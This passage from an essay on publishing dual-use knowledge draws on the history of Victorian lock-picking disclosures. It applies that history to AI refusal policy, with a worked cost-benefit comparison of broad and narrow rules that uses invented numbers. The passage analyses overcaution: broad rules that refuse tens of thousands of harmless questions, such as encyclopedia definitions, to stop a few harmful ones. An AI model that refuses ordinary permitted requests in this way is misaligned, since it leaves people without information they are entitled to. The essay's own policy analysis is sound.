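The best reply, from Shevlane and Dafoe, is that knowledge helps defenders only if there is an effective remedy and people can adopt it. Software often meets both conditions, because programmers may be able to repair a weakness within weeks and can send the repair to users over the internet. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in systems where one master key opens every door in a building. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world. Locksmiths called him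 irresponsible.

In biology and nuclear physics, there may be no remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. Such knowledge may help attackers much more than defenders.

But a centrifuge design is much more detailed than a definition. In a footnote, Shevlane and Dafoe add that basic knowledge of nuclear bombs, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, would be useful for defence. A definition can therefore favour defenders even when detailed instructions favour attackers. Phishing is a clearer case, because defending against it is mostly a matter of recognising it.

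Being told about a danger is not always enough to protect people from it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. Everybody relies on familiar voices to identify callers, and stopping would be a burden. A warning might also make people distrust genuine calls. Even so, an employee who knows that such fakes exist can at least ring back before sending money.

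### Did openness about locks help?

Events after 1851 only partly support Hobbs and Dodd. Churchill found that leading firms soon brought out improved locks. Inventors also applied for many new patents, several for designs meant to defeat Hobbs's method, although a change in patent law in 1852 had made applying more attractive.

The crime wave that *The Times* feared does not seem to have happened. In 1856 Price reported that he had looked for a case of a thief picking a good modern lock and had found none. Ten years later he examined 36 recent cases of safe-breaking, and only two involved lock-picking. His evidence suggests that the explanation did little harm, though it is not conclusive, since he sold safes himself and an owner may not know that a thief has picked a lock.

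One likely reason is that the explanation wasn't enough. Hobbs had needed 51 hours over 16 days to open the Bramah lock, with free access to it throughout. The passage in Price makes the same point. Its author thought Hobbs had taught every lock-picker in England the method, provided they had "the requisite tools and fingers".

Price's findings also count against part of Hobbs and Dodd's argument. If rogues already knew how to pick the best locks, they rarely used that knowledge, preferring easier methods. In the railway bullion robbery of 1855 they copied the keys, and in an 1865 burglary at a London jeweller's they forced the safe open and left its lock alone. Churchill thinks the lock-picking contests may have made property less secure in one respect, because they led manufacturers to concentrate on locks and neglect the safes around them.

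Hobbs and Dodd also had interests of their own. Hobbs had come to Britain to represent an American lock company, and publicity about the faults of British locks was good for its business. It helped his rivals too. Sales at Chubb, whose lock he had also picked, roughly doubled over the 1850s, though Churchill attributes part of this to a stronger economy.

The book also treats everyone who might benefit from openness as needing the same information. A banker needed to know that a burglar might pick the bank's lock, and which other locks were better. Only lock designers needed to know Hobbs's method for picking locks. A newspaper could have published the warning and left the method for lockmakers to share among themselves, though outsiders would then have found it harder to check whether the warning was true.

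So the argument from defenders' needs is strongest for the kind of explanation a definition gives. It justifies explaining what phishing or SQL injection is, or which cleaning products are dangerous together, because ordinary people can act on that information. It does not show that everyone should have the detailed method, and it is weakest where no defence exists.

### What four extra cases are worth

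A developer cannot write a rule for one student. If a student is refused a definition, the fact that they are only a student is a good reason to regret the refusal, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the model's answers as "more like policies than individual choices" and asks the model to imagine that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. If they ask which household chemicals people shouldn't mix, most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and the few who aren't gain little from the answer, so the model should give it.

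Whether a model should answer depends on more than the proportion of people asking who mean harm. Anthropic thinks some tasks are so dangerous that a model should refuse them even if only one person in a million would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the answer lets them do little damage or is very valuable to everyone else.

This affects the choice between two rules, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model receives a million questions about biology, 100 of them from people who want to do harm. A broad rule blocks anything that sounds related to a dangerous subject, while a narrow rule allows definitions and other basic explanations.

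| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions stopped | 99 | 95 |
| Harmful questions missed | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless questions refused | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of harmless questions refused | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless questions refused for each harmful one stopped | 505 | 53 |

Assume that the broad rule stops everything the narrow one does. It then stops four more harmful questions, at the price of refusing 45,000 more harmless ones, or 11,250 for each extra harmful question. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the four people would have done with the answers. The broad rule is better if:

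4 · p · H > 45,000 · c

Here p is the chance that refusing one of the four questions prevents a harmful act, H is the damage that act would do, and c is the loss from refusing one harmless question, which is mostly wasted time but can include money. Anthropic, for example, charges for some biology questions that its classifier blocks before the model has produced any answer. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

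Suppose that each harmless refusal costs $1 and that a successful attack would do $1 billion in damage. If the four people wanted expert help with a weapon, refusing each of them might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an attack. The expected benefit would be 4 × 1/10,000 × $1 billion, or $400,000, and the cost would be $45,000. On these figures, the broad rule is clearly better, even though nearly everyone it refuses is innocent.

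Now suppose the four people had asked for definitions they could find in an encyclopedia a minute later. Refusing them would prevent almost nothing, yet the broad rule would also refuse 45,000 harmless questions. Even with a billion dollars at stake, p would have to be at least about one in 89,000 to justify the extra refusals, and it is hard to believe p is that high for a definition in a school textbook.

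A fallback lowers c, the cost of each mistake. If a weaker model answers the harmless questions well, each mistake might cost ten cents instead of a dollar, and the 45,000 extra mistakes would cost $4,500. That makes a broad rule much easier to justify if the four questions were dangerous, but the rule still has almost no benefit if they were definitions.

A developer therefore has to look at which questions the narrow rule misses as well as how many. Some may be requests for definitions from malicious people, which the rule allows because it deliberately lets everyone ask for a definition. Others may be skilfully disguised requests for expert help, and these could matter more than all 95 questions that both rules stop. Linder and colleagues observe that in cybersecurity a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. The two rules' success rates, 99% and 95%, would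 be the same whichever kind of question the narrow rule missed.
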